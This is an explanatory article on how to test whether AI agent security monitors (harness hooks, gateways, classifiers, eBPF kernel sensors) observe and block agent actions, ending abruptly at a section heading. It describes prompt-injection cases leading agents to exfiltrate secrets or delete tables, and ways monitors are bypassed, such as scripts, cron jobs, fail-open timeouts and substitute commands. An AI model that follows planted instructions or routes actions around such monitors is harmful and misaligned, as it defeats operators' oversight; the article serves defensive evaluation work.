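# How to test whether an AI security monitor observes what an agent does

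## AI agents, their actions and the places where a monitor can sit

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files or calling other services. Companies give agents access to internal data and working systems, and their security and compliance staff then need to know what the agents did there. Runtime monitors are sold to meet this need. They are security products that watch an agent while it runs and record, flag or block what it does. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of which agent actions such products examine, lists gateways that carry the traffic between an agent and its tools, guardrails that screen the text going into and out of the model, and tools that watch from inside the operating system. These products collect quite different information, and the differences follow from how an agent works.

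### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces output such as text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that the harness decides when the loop stops. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, is one example.

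A model requests an action with a tool call, a structured message that names an operation and gives its arguments, and other software carries it out. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the sequence, in which the model returns a function call, the developer's code runs the function, and the code passes the output back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour. A tool call is therefore good evidence of what the model asked for but weaker evidence of what happened, because the harness may refuse the request, the operation may fail, or the command may do more than its name suggests.

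Some tools are functions inside the harness, while others belong to a tool server, a separate program that offers operations to agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages between a harness and its tool servers. The sample request in MCP's *Architecture overview* calls a tool named `weather_current` with the place "San Francisco" and the units "imperial". If the tool server runs on a remote machine, these messages travel over HTTP. If it runs locally, under the MCP specification the harness's client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, so a device on the network cannot read them.

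A process is a running program. It can start other processes, called child processes, and those can start more. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, the memory and the network hardware. To write a file or open a connection, an ordinary process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

A monitor can sit at several points in this arrangement. A prompt filter reads text on its way to the model and the reply on its way back. A gateway sits on the network route between the harness and the model, or between the harness and its tool servers. A hook is a point in the harness or the operating system where a monitor's code runs when an event occurs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs harness hooks when the user submits a prompt and before and after nearly every tool call, and passes the details of the event to the attached code.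 A kernel sensor records process, file and network operations as the kernel handles them. On Linux, it often uses a mechanism called eBPF.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the September figures to a quarterly sales report. The harness sends the request to the model along with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call for the shell, the program that runs typed commands, with the argument `python3 refresh.py`. The harness runs the command on its own machine, without a tool server. This starts a shell process, which starts Python, which runs the script. The script writes the new figures into `report.csv` and opens a connection to an outside machine. The script then prints "Report updated", and the harness returns that line to the model. The model replies to the user that the report is ready.

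| Step | Prompt filter | Gateway | Harness hook | Kernel sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User makes the request | The sentence | The sentence, if on the route to the model | The sentence | A connection from the harness to the model provider, without its content |
| Model requests the command | The command, if the filter reads tool calls | The command, if on the route to the model | Tool name and full command, before anything runs | Network traffic, without its content |
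| Command starts the script | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A shell process, then a Python process as its child |
| Script writes the file | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The Python process opening `report.csv` for writing |
| Script opens the connection | Nothing | Nothing, unless outbound traffic must pass through it | Nothing | The Python process connecting to an address and port |
| Result returns to the model | "Report updated", if the filter reads tool results | "Report updated", if on the route to the model | "Report updated" | Network traffic, without its content |

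The connection may have fetched an exchange rate or sent the sales figures to a stranger. Of the four monitors, only the kernel sensor records the connection, and it doesn't record the request for a report. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split in a case where hidden instructions on a web page lead a programming agent to insert a backdoor. An application-level monitor records a successful "execute script" call, a system monitor records a shell process writing to a file, and neither record shows that the task has changed.

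The table also depends on how the agent connects to its tools. If a remote tool server had run the command, a gateway on that route would have recorded the request, but a kernel sensor on the local machine would have missed the processes because they would have started on the remote one. The gateway may never receive the user's original sentence, because under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol the full conversation stays with the host application and each server receives only what it needs. According to the July release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), HTTP requests now carry the method and the tool name in their headers, so a gateway can route and authorize them without parsing the message body. A gateway that reads only those two headers can record that the agent called `search` but not what it searched for.

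Toyoda and colleagues point out that kernel records include processes unrelated to the agent and do not identify the tool call behind an operation, so someone has to match operations to tool calls afterwards.

### Four claims that run together

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reads from an event store with "append-only, tamper-evident recording of all agent actions", and concludes that the monitor has "a complete, trustworthy record". But tamper evidence only reveals later changes to entries, not actions that were never recorded. If a harness hook fed such a store during the report task, the store would hold an accurate record of the shell command but no record of any connection.

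First, the action must reach the monitor. A monitor's coverage is the share of executed actions that pass a point where the monitor can examine them, and a harmful action that never reaches the monitor is an unseen action. Whole applications can go unmonitored in this way. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report that some agents at their company, the monitoring vendor Datadog, sent requests straight to model providers, so an inventory that relied on gateway traffic would have missed them.

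The second is that the monitor recorded it. A product can examine an event and keep only part of it, or nothing. Filtering out even routine events can cause errors, as Ferrando (2026) shows in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* with a rule that counts observations. If an approval must fall within the last six observations, and the monitor discards routine diagnostics before it counts, an old approval can wrongly qualify as recent. It also matters which event the record describes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates an agent's transcript, which may end with "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. A log of tool calls is closer to the transcript than to the outcome.

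The third claim is that the monitor judged the action correctly. A harmful action that reached the monitor and passed as acceptable is an unflagged action. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as "checked" when it crosses a point where the product can evaluate it, and they warn that this implies nothing about the quality of the decision. Ferrando gives the limit a formal statement. Let obs(h) be what the monitor receives from a history of events h, and let b(h) be the right answer for that history. An exact monitor is possible only if, for every two histories that can occur,

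obs(h) = obs(h′) implies b(h) = b(h′).

One version of `refresh.py` might fetch an exchange rate while another uploads the report. A hook that examines only the command receives `python3 refresh.py` both times, so it must either allow the upload or block the harmless fetch too. Better rules or a better classifier cannot help, because the command does not show which version will run. A kernel sensor might tell them apart by the network address they contact, but not if both use the same cloud-storage service.

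The fourth is that an outsider can check the record. This requires a reference record, which is a record of what was executed, made by a sensor the tested product does not control. Toyoda and colleagues treat a product's own decision log as a set of claims and check them against the output of a separate kernel sensor, which no component under test can select or modify. When that sensor is absent, their software labels every result as self-reported and unverified.

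A reviewer can compare a vendor's claim with this list. According to Levine and colleagues, Datadog's product evaluates prompts, responses and tool calls "in an instrumented agent workflow". This claim describes what reaches the monitor, but only for instrumented agents, and it includes no figure for how often the evaluation is right.

### Monitoring and blocking

A monitor can record an action without having had any chance to stop it. Ferrando distinguishes an observation event, which reports activity without delaying it, from a decision event, which holds the operation until a verdict arrives. Timing alone does not show which of the two a product has, because a message can reach the monitor before the tool runs and still be only an observation event if nothing waits for the answer.

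Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a hook that blocks commands. A script reads the shell command that Claude Code is about to run and returns "deny" if the command contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The hook would still allow `python3 refresh.py`, even if that script deleted the same directory.

For a guarantee of prevention, Ferrando requires four things:

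- Every effect passes through a decision point.
- Decisions and effects happen in sequence, so that each verdict applies to the actual state of affairs.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe operation.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the operation.

Configuration often determines whether the last condition holds. When no usable verdict arrives, a fail-open product lets the operation proceed and a fail-closed product stops it. In the report task, a hook does not meet the first condition, because the script's connection never passes through the hook.

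Blocking can also come too late. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill (an add-on for Claude Code) whose commands read a login token and sent it to an attacker while the harness was still preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to run the skill, so a log of its inputs and outputs would show a successful refusal even though the attacker already had the token.

Conversely, an action can fail without any monitor examining it. A firewall that blocks all direct outbound connections would have stopped the script's connection, and Toyoda and colleagues count such cases as "prevented", separately from "checked". They treat a denial that a product reports as confirmed only if the kernel record contains no sign of the action.

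### Counting the errors

To score a monitor's judgement, a tester needs to know which actions were harmful and count four outcomes. A true positive is a harmful action that the monitor flags, and a false negative is one that it does not flag. A false positive is an acceptable action that the monitor flags, and a true negative is one that it does not flag. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
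|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 true positives | 49 false positives | 61 |
| Not flagged | 8 false negatives | 931 true negatives | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, the remaining 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the monitor flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that concern harmful actions, 12 of 61, or about 20%. The false-positive rate and precision reflect the same 49 false alarms but give very different impressions of the product, so a buyer needs both figures from the vendor.

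Measured recall also depends on where the list of harmful actions comes from. Suppose a monitor missed 8 of 20 harmful actions: 4 that it never saw and 4 that it saw but didn't flag. A tester who works only from the monitor's log will find 16 harmful actions and compute a recall of 75% instead of 60%.

The tester must also define what counts as one action. If each tool call is an action, the harmful version of `python3 refresh.py` is an unflagged action, because a hook received the call and let it pass. If each network connection is an action, the same event is an unseen action, because the hook never received the connection.

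### Where opinions divide

Levine and colleagues argue that a monitor belongs where prompts, responses and tool calls pass, because an analyst needs them to connect an action with the request that led to it. The other view is that it belongs in the operating system because, as Zheng and colleagues argue, an agent's commands and child processes must go through the kernel whatever the harness reports. Buyers and vendors also disagree about whether a vendor's own logs and test results can establish what its product observed, or whether that takes a reference record and a test that outsiders can repeat.

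## The case for monitoring prompts, responses and tool requests

Suppose a user tells an agent to email a customer named John Doe. The agent looks up his address and prepares the email, but adds an attacker as a blind-copy recipient. Microsoft gives this example in its developer documentation for Copilot Studio, a service for building agents that run in Microsoft's cloud. A mail server would receive an ordinary message from an authorized sender. A monitor that has the user's request, the lookup result and the arguments of the pending tool call can detect that the attacker's address came from neither the user nor the lookup. It can also block the message before the agent sends it.

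An agent's tool calls begin as model output, so an attacker who can influence that output can trigger tool calls without breaking into any system. Microsoft (2026), which sells the security product Defender, argues that the resulting actions can stay entirely within the agent's permissions, which makes them hard to detect with traditional controls. For example, an access control can confirm that the agent's account is allowed to send email, but only the conversation shows whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

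### What the conversation explains

Levine and colleagues report that application logs can record an agent's final API call (its request to another service) without the prompt, retrieved text or tool result that led to it. Suppose a log shows that an agent read a customer's payment details. The customer or an attacker may have asked for them, or the agent may have followed instructions planted in a document. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, though an analyst would respond to each differently.

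Credentials cause a similar problem. If an agent uses a developer's access token, the receiving service may record only the developer's identity. Levine and colleagues therefore want a trace to connect the person who started the work, the agent that requested the action and the account the service authenticated.

Datadog sells a monitor, AI Guard, that collects this kind of trace, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning holds without the product. One of Levine and colleagues' detections links a prompt flagged for attempted data theft to credentials in a tool result from the same session. They treat a match as a lead to investigate, because it does not prove that any data left the system.

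### Classifiers on prompts and replies

A classifier assigns text to categories such as "safe" or "prompt injection" (text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions). Before text reaches the model, the monitor's code sends it to the classifier. If the result is acceptable, the code passes the text to the model. Otherwise, it stops the request or returns a fixed reply. The same check can run on the model's answer before the user receives it.

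Many products extend this check to tools. *Protect AWS Strands Agents with Datadog AI Guard*, by Akinnibi, George and colleagues, describes a plugin that runs before and after each model call and each tool call. The plugin raises an error when it blocks a prompt or an answer. It cancels a blocked tool call and gives a reason, and it replaces the content of a blocked tool result.

Matsuzaki (2026), in *Securing AI agents*, tested AI Guard on a planted instruction. The user asked an agent to read and summarize an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The issue contained an order to fetch a secret and include it in the reply. AI Guard made six checks:

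| Text checked | Verdict | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Safe | 1.83 s |
| Call to read the issue | Safe | 1.88 s |
| Text of the issue | Unsafe: indirect prompt injection | 1.46 s |
| Call to fetch the secret | Unsafe: data exfiltration | 2.16 s |
| The returned secret | Unsafe: sensitive data, indirect prompt injection | 1.56 s |
| Final answer | Unsafe: data exfiltration, jailbreak | 1.55 s |

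A filter on the user's request alone would have missed this attack, since the request was harmless. The later checks gave the monitor four chances to catch it and took about 10.4 seconds in total. Matsuzaki had switched blocking off to follow the attack to its end, so the test shows detection but not prevention. The test also covers only one attack, which the vendor wrote. AI Guard's sensitivity runs from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most lenient), and Matsuzaki used 0.85. A stricter setting would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, so an error rate for such a product means little without the setting used.

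Anthropic applies a classifier to tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode. One reason, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve every command stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from August 14. The classifier may still allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the model has too little context about the environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

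### Gateways that read tool traffic

To use a gateway, an administrator configures the harness to send its tool requests to the gateway's address instead of the tool server's. The gateway reads the tool name and arguments, applies its rules, and either forwards the request or returns a refusal. The result comes back through the gateway, which can inspect it too. The payroll company Gusto routes its MCP traffic through a proxy with tool guards and prompt inspection, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. One gateway can serve many agents without changes to their code.

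However, the right decision about a request may depend on something that happened elsewhere. Ferrando tested this with AgenticRV, software that connects monitors to agents through adapters, which are code that wraps particular operations. The rule was that an agent could report on an incident only after someone had approved that same incident. Approvals went through a local tool, and reports went to an MCP server.

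When the monitor received both MCP messages and approvals, it blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When it received only the MCP messages, it had no evidence of any approval, so it also blocked the two safe reports. When Ferrando restored the approvals but removed the incident identifiers, the monitor allowed a report on one incident because someone had approved another. A gateway that reads every MCP message correctly can still lack the information it needs to decide whether to allow a report.

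### Hooks that receive each tool call

Prempti is a free, experimental monitor for Claude Code from the developers of Falco, an open-source tool that detects suspicious activity on servers. It runs on the user's machine without administrator rights. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, describes its path:

1. Before each tool call, Claude Code runs Prempti's hook.
2. An interceptor program sends the details to Falco through a local connection.
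3. Falco compares them with a set of written rules.
4. The matching rules produce a verdict of allow, deny or ask.
5. The interceptor returns the verdict to the agent.

"Deny" stops the call and gives the agent a reason, while "ask" leaves the decision to the user. These verdicts take effect only in guardrails mode, which is the default. In monitor mode, Prempti evaluates and logs every call but enforces nothing. Grasso recommends running a few sessions in this mode before turning on blocking.

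Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* presents readable rules as an advantage over proprietary scoring. Grasso's sample rule blocks commands that feed downloaded text straight into a shell. It searches for `| bash`, with a space, so it would miss `|bash`. A reviewer can find that gap by reading the rule, whereas finding it in a classifier would require testing. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, published a version that also searches for `|bash`.

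Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that a hook's settings can also limit which calls it receives, by tool name and by command. If either filter fails to match, Claude Code skips the hook and the call proceeds. Hooks from settings files also run inside subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. The hook's input identifies which subagent made the call.

### How Aegis handles one call

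*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source monitor from two universities that blocks tool calls before they run. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback. Planted text leads the model to request a database command that reads the users table and then deletes the `audit_log` table.

The developer has added two lines to the agent's program. They modify the software library through which the program talks to the model, so that each tool call waits while Aegis sends its name and arguments to a decision server. Yuan and colleagues call this server a gateway, although the tool traffic does not travel through it and it only returns verdicts. The server then works in four steps:

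1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text inside nested fields, down to 32 levels and up to 10,000 pieces. If it has to cut anything off, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It scans the text for 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks and access to credential files. Here it finds a second database command after a semicolon. The content outranks the tool's name, so a harmless name does not hide a dangerous argument.
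3. It applies the operator's policies. One sample policy rejects any database query that contains a word such as `DELETE` or `DROP`.
4. It blocks a call that violates a policy, holds a high-risk call for a person to review, and allows the rest. During a hold the agent pauses, for up to five minutes, until a reviewer chooses to allow or block the call.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test. It also flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, although one of the paper's charts is labelled 8.1.

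Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks themselves, using techniques from a published list of security risks and from earlier benchmarks. Six of the seven attack categories match categories in the scanner, and the extraction step addresses the seventh, text buried deep in nested fields. The perfect score is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended, but weak evidence about attacks they did not anticipate, which they admit the rules may miss. Even for familiar attacks, a sample of 48 is too small to rule out a miss rate of several percent.

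All six false positives were legitimate database queries that used OR in a condition, such as a search for customers in either of two regions. The 500 calls also included file reads, web requests and text processing, so the false-positive rate could be much higher than 1.2% for an agent that mostly queries databases.

Aegis also makes little use of the main advantage of its position, because its server receives the tool's name and arguments but not the user's request. It therefore cannot distinguish a deletion the user ordered from one an attacker planted. AI Guard evaluated the conversation as well, and each of its checks in Matsuzaki's test took well over a hundred times as long as Aegis's.

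### Judging a sequence of steps

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. Ferrando ran seven scripted workflows in which an agent could repair a system only after a recent approval and a recent backup point. The agent could send reports only if they contained no secrets and went to approved destinations. One monitor tracked the order of events and another read the reports. Each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe requests, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. These counts show that the two kinds of information complement each other, but they don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because Ferrando wrote both the rules and the requests.

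The data company Snowflake argues that guardrails on single prompts or actions cannot detect this kind of risk. It has built a system that examines an agent's whole series of steps, which it plans to offer to customers in its Cortex AI Gateway. A small, cheap model screens every series and passes suspicious ones to a more capable model, which also receives context such as the user's role and authority.

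Snowflake tried the system on about 6,000 sessions from staff employed to test its security by attacking its systems. The system initially found risky activity for every one of them, then issued no alerts once it took their authorization into account. This supports the argument for using context, because the same commands from another employee could be an attack. The trial does not show that the system would raise an alert in that case.

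In a second trial, on about 12,000 series from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One case was a real problem because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were ordinary software development that resembled a network scan. Snowflake now processes about 18,000 series a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36, which is few enough to review. However, Snowflake does not report how many harmful series the system missed.

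Judging a sequence of actions also makes it harder to stop an action early, because the evidence may be complete only after the harm is done. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, a planted instruction in a shared document makes an agent read a confidential file and email it to an attacker. Defender blocks the email, but only after the agent has read the file.

### Agents on a provider's machines

A company that uses a hosted agent usually cannot install a sensor on the machine that runs it, so it can monitor only what the provider passes on. Before a Copilot Studio agent uses a tool, the service sends a request to the company's chosen monitor, which replies with "allow" or "block". The request always includes the user's message and the tool's arguments. The chat history and earlier tool results are optional fields, so the company should check whether the monitor receives them.

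Other providers pass less information to the developer's code. Matsuzaki ran the same GitHub attack on a managed agent in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI applications. There the developer's code runs only in the function that carries out a tool call, and it receives the call's arguments but not the conversation. That code could detect the secret in the tool's output, but it could not check whether the call made sense given the user's request.

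A monitor must also reply quickly enough to block a tool request. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Copilot Studio agent runs the tool if the monitor does not reply within 1,000 milliseconds. All six AI Guard checks in Matsuzaki's test took longer than that, so a monitor of that speed would never block anything on Copilot Studio. Pangea, which sells a monitor for this interface, says instead that after a timeout the service applies whatever error behavior the customer has configured. A reviewer can find out which happens by deliberately delaying a reply. AI Guard's plugin for Strands similarly lets the agent continue if a network error makes Datadog's service unreachable.

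### Calls that go around the monitor

The makers of these tools admit that the tools cover only the calls routed through them. Ferrando writes, "Coverage requires use of the wrapper or handler." Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass Aegis's added code, such as a direct request to another service. Datadog's *SDK* describes checks at points the developer chooses in the agent's code, so any point the developer overlooks goes unchecked.

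In Ferrando's own demonstration, AgenticRV recorded no model calls because the agent contacted the model through a plain web client instead of a component that the adapter supports. AgenticRV could still block the agent's tools, because Ferrando had wrapped those separately. It can record the progress updates that a remote agent sends, but it cannot control that agent's internal steps.

Coverage can also depend on where an agent runs. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not read the settings file in a developer's home directory, so a hook installed there runs on the laptop but not in the cloud. Administrators can set organization-wide hooks that users cannot switch off in their own settings. Even with a hook or gateway installed, a reviewer still has to measure what share of an agent's actions reaches it.

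Prempti receives a command but not the operations that follow, as with `refresh.py` in the report task. If an agent compiles a malicious program and runs it, Prempti receives only `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`. Grasso recommends recording what the program does with Falco's original sensor, which works in the Linux kernel.

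## The case for monitoring the operating system

A compiled program like the one that Prempti cannot follow still has to go through the kernel to read files, start other programs or open connections. A sensor in the kernel can record these operations even if the harness logs nothing, which is the main argument for monitoring the operating system.

A tool-call monitor can also miss actions in ordinary programming work. An agent may write a script that contains `git commit`, give it a harmless name, and run it later. A rule that searches tool calls for `git commit` won't match the later request, but the kernel still has to start Git.

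Bendkowski and Simon (2026) point out in *Prompts Are Not the Whole Story* that an agent writes its own application logs, which can differ from what happened on the machine. A prompt is an even weaker guide, since an alarming one may lead to nothing and an innocent one may lead to a malicious download. Bendkowski and Simon write for Oligo, which sells runtime monitoring, but they do not consider system records sufficient either. They criticize existing endpoint tools for recording processes without linking them to the agent's code.

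Zheng and colleagues add that agent frameworks change often, and a monitor built into one has to change with it. System calls change much more slowly, so one sensor can cover many agents without edits to their code.

### How an eBPF sensor works

On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator add small programs to a running kernel. A sensor built this way works as follows:

1. A developer writes a program for a particular event, such as the start of a process, and compiles it into a general-purpose code called bytecode.
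2. A privileged process asks the kernel to load it. According to the eBPF project's *eBPF Documentation*, ordinary processes cannot do this unless an administrator has enabled unprivileged use.
3. A part of the kernel called the verifier checks the program and rejects it if it might crash the system or never finish.
4. The kernel translates the bytecode into the machine's own instructions and attaches the program to a hook.
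5. Whenever the event happens, the kernel runs the program, which copies details of the event into a buffer. An ordinary program outside the kernel reads the buffer and does the analysis.

The Linux kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes the check as two passes. One looks for loops and instructions that could never run. The other simulates every possible path through the program and tracks what kind of value each register, a small storage slot in the processor, holds at each step. For example, if the program adds two memory addresses, the verifier no longer accepts the result as an address. These checks protect the kernel from a faulty sensor, but they do not establish that the sensor records the right events.

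For the report task, a sensor could attach programs to process creation, file opening and outgoing connections. Linux gives every process a number, and the record of a new process includes its parent's number. If the harness is process 4100, the sensor starts with a list that contains only 4100. It adds 4101 when the harness starts the shell, and 4102 when the shell starts Python. It keeps events from processes on the list and drops the rest. The write to `report.csv` and the outgoing connection both carry the number 4102, so an analyst can trace them back to the harness. Linux reuses these numbers, so the sensor has to delete each entry when the process ends, or it may attribute an unrelated program's work to the agent.

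### How AgentSight connects requests to operations

AgentSight, the open-source monitor that Zheng and colleagues built, records the agent's conversation with the model along with its system operations.

A harness normally encrypts its traffic to the model provider with TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, so a network device between them can't read it. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to two functions in the encryption library on the agent's machine. The harness passes plain text to `SSL_write` for encryption and gets decrypted text back from `SSL_read`. AgentSight copies the text at those two points, so it doesn't need a proxy or changes to the harness.

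Other eBPF programs record processes, files and connections. AgentSight then links these events to the model's replies with three signals:

- **Process tree:** the event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply.
- **Arguments:** a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

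When the model replies with `python3 refresh.py` and Python starts a moment later with that file name, all three signals agree. The script's later connection matches no text in the reply, so AgentSight has to follow it through the process tree. A second language model then reads the combined trace and judges whether it looks suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on an agent that had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt that made the agent send the system's `/etc/passwd` file, a list of user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. This was a single staged attack, so it shows the method can work but doesn't measure recall or the false alarm rate.

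### When the process tree breaks

Suppose a compromised agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the Linux service that runs commands at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. Cron is not a descendant of the agent, and the delay far exceeds half a second. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how AgentSight can fail to trace the connection back to the agent.

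Their own monitor, AgentLoupe, labels each exchange with the model and stores the label in the kernel. A process that writes a file passes its label to the file, and a process that later opens the file receives the label. In the cron test, the script still carried the label of the exchange that had produced it, so AgentLoupe could trace the later connection to that exchange.

Both monitors add little time. Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight over three runs of each task, and Bao and colleagues measured both systems over five runs of similar tasks on another machine:

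| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight slowed the agent's task by an average of 2.9% in the original test. Differences of a percentage point or two mean little, because the model's response time varies between runs. With label tracking off, compilation even appeared to run 0.1% faster under AgentLoupe than with no monitor. The figures measure only the delay to the agent's task and exclude the resources a second model needs to read the traces.

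### Agent-Warden's narrower record

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow influence through processes and regular files, and make no attempt to collect prompts. Their monitor gives each process or file a mark of 1 if it has a link to the agent and 0 if it does not. Four rules spread the mark:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that created it.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
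- A process that reads a marked file receives the mark.
- A marked process that ends marks its parent.

If influence passes from u to v at time t, the update is

τ_v(t+1) = τ_v(t) OR τ_u(t),

where τ is the mark. An entity with a mark therefore keeps it, whatever it does next. The last rule deliberately links too much, since a parent receives the mark even if it never uses the child's output. Cui and colleagues accept these false links so that a short-lived helper process cannot break the chain.

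In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an application reports about itself, did not record that read. The test covered two storage methods on each of two machines, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each combination. Because the runs repeated one planned scenario, they show that the software follows its rules reliably, not that the rules suit every attack. Monitoring added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of an artificial workload of process and file operations.

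Cui and colleagues state that Agent-Warden does not track network connections, pipes between programs, files that a program maps into memory, or io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output. Its file marks can also disappear after a reboot or when the machine runs short of memory. In the report task, it would record the write to `report.csv` but miss the outgoing connection, which is the event an investigator would most want. A reviewer still has to check which events a "kernel-level" sensor collects, because the term only describes where the sensor sits.

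### How many rules a kernel sensor can decide

Even a complete record would not answer every question a company has about its agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the work on AgentSight, studied the rules that programmers write for agents. It examined 64 popular code repositories that contained `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, files of instructions that a programming agent reads. Language-model agents extracted and labelled 2,116 statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set a condition on some action.

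| What a check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of language or reasoning | 17% | Explain the reasoning before a change |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` in code |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several system events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

ActPlane's kernel hooks can check the 607 policies in the last two groups, about 45% of the total. A record of processes, file paths and connections is not enough to check the remaining 55%. A buyer who needs those policies enforced has to add something that reads text, such as a harness hook that receives the proposed edit or a program that checks the finished code.

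Tool-call monitors cannot fully enforce the 45% either, because a script can contain the forbidden command. Rules that depend on several events are even harder to enforce, because the monitor must track what has happened since the last relevant change. Such rules appeared in 81% of the repositories.

The percentages aren't weighted by risk, so a preference about code style counts as much as a ban on sending secrets over the network. The rules also come from programming projects, and a customer-service agent could have a very different mix.

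The study also found that about 74% of the policies that concern the system or file contents depend on facts outside their own wording, which limits both kinds of monitor. For example, "Run all the tests" cannot become a kernel rule until someone knows which command runs the tests in that project. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent is well placed to supply this knowledge because it has already read the repository.

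### ActPlane's design and results

ActPlane lets an agent or another author write rules in a small language, then compiles them for an eBPF program. One sample rule stops `git commit` unless the project's tests have passed since the last change to a source file. To enforce this rule, ActPlane tracks the edits, the test command, its exit code and the commit. Like AgentLoupe, it attaches labels to processes and files and passes them on.

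A rule can "block" an operation before it happens, "kill" the process after the operation, or "notify", which only sends advice. ActPlane also returns a reason, so the agent gets more than a permission error and learns that it must run the tests.

An agent that writes its own rules might write weak ones, especially after an attack. ActPlane therefore loads rules from a higher authority before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but cannot remove those rules. It could still get around a rule that names a command, for example by using its own substitute for Git. The substitute's file and network operations would remain visible.

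Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the 607 policies with five recorded runs each. Two of the five runs obeyed the policy. The other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a file whose purpose looked harmless. After replaying each run, the testers let an agent continue for up to five steps. They counted a violation as correctly handled only if the agent returned to compliance, and a compliant run as correctly handled only if the monitor did not wrongly interfere.

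| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks information between tools | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without its explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The systems performed about equally on direct violations. The three tool-level systems fell almost to zero on indirect ones, as the case for kernel monitoring predicts. But two-thirds of the violations in the test were indirect by design, so the overall gap would be smaller for agents that mostly break rules openly.

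The version without explanations detected 75.4% of violations, nearly as many as the full system's 77.2%, but the agent rarely complied in response. Most of the difference between 53.7% and 75.8% therefore comes from telling the agent what to do. The full system also disrupted 18 of the compliant runs, or 24%. The testers had chosen those runs to resemble violations, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in everyday work, but it shows that a kernel sensor with a badly written rule raises false alarms like any other monitor.

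On a separate set of 361 workplace tasks, agents without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, using rules that a language model had written from the task descriptions. The 28 it did not stop involved harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes inside a separate service. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

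With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane increased the time to replay an agent session by 1.9% and the time to compile the Linux kernel by 6.5%. The highest reported overhead, with 100 rules, was 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements. The current hooks also cover less than the design calls for. In a test by Toyoda and colleagues, ActPlane checked 7 of 15 fixed actions.

### Sysdig's seven processes

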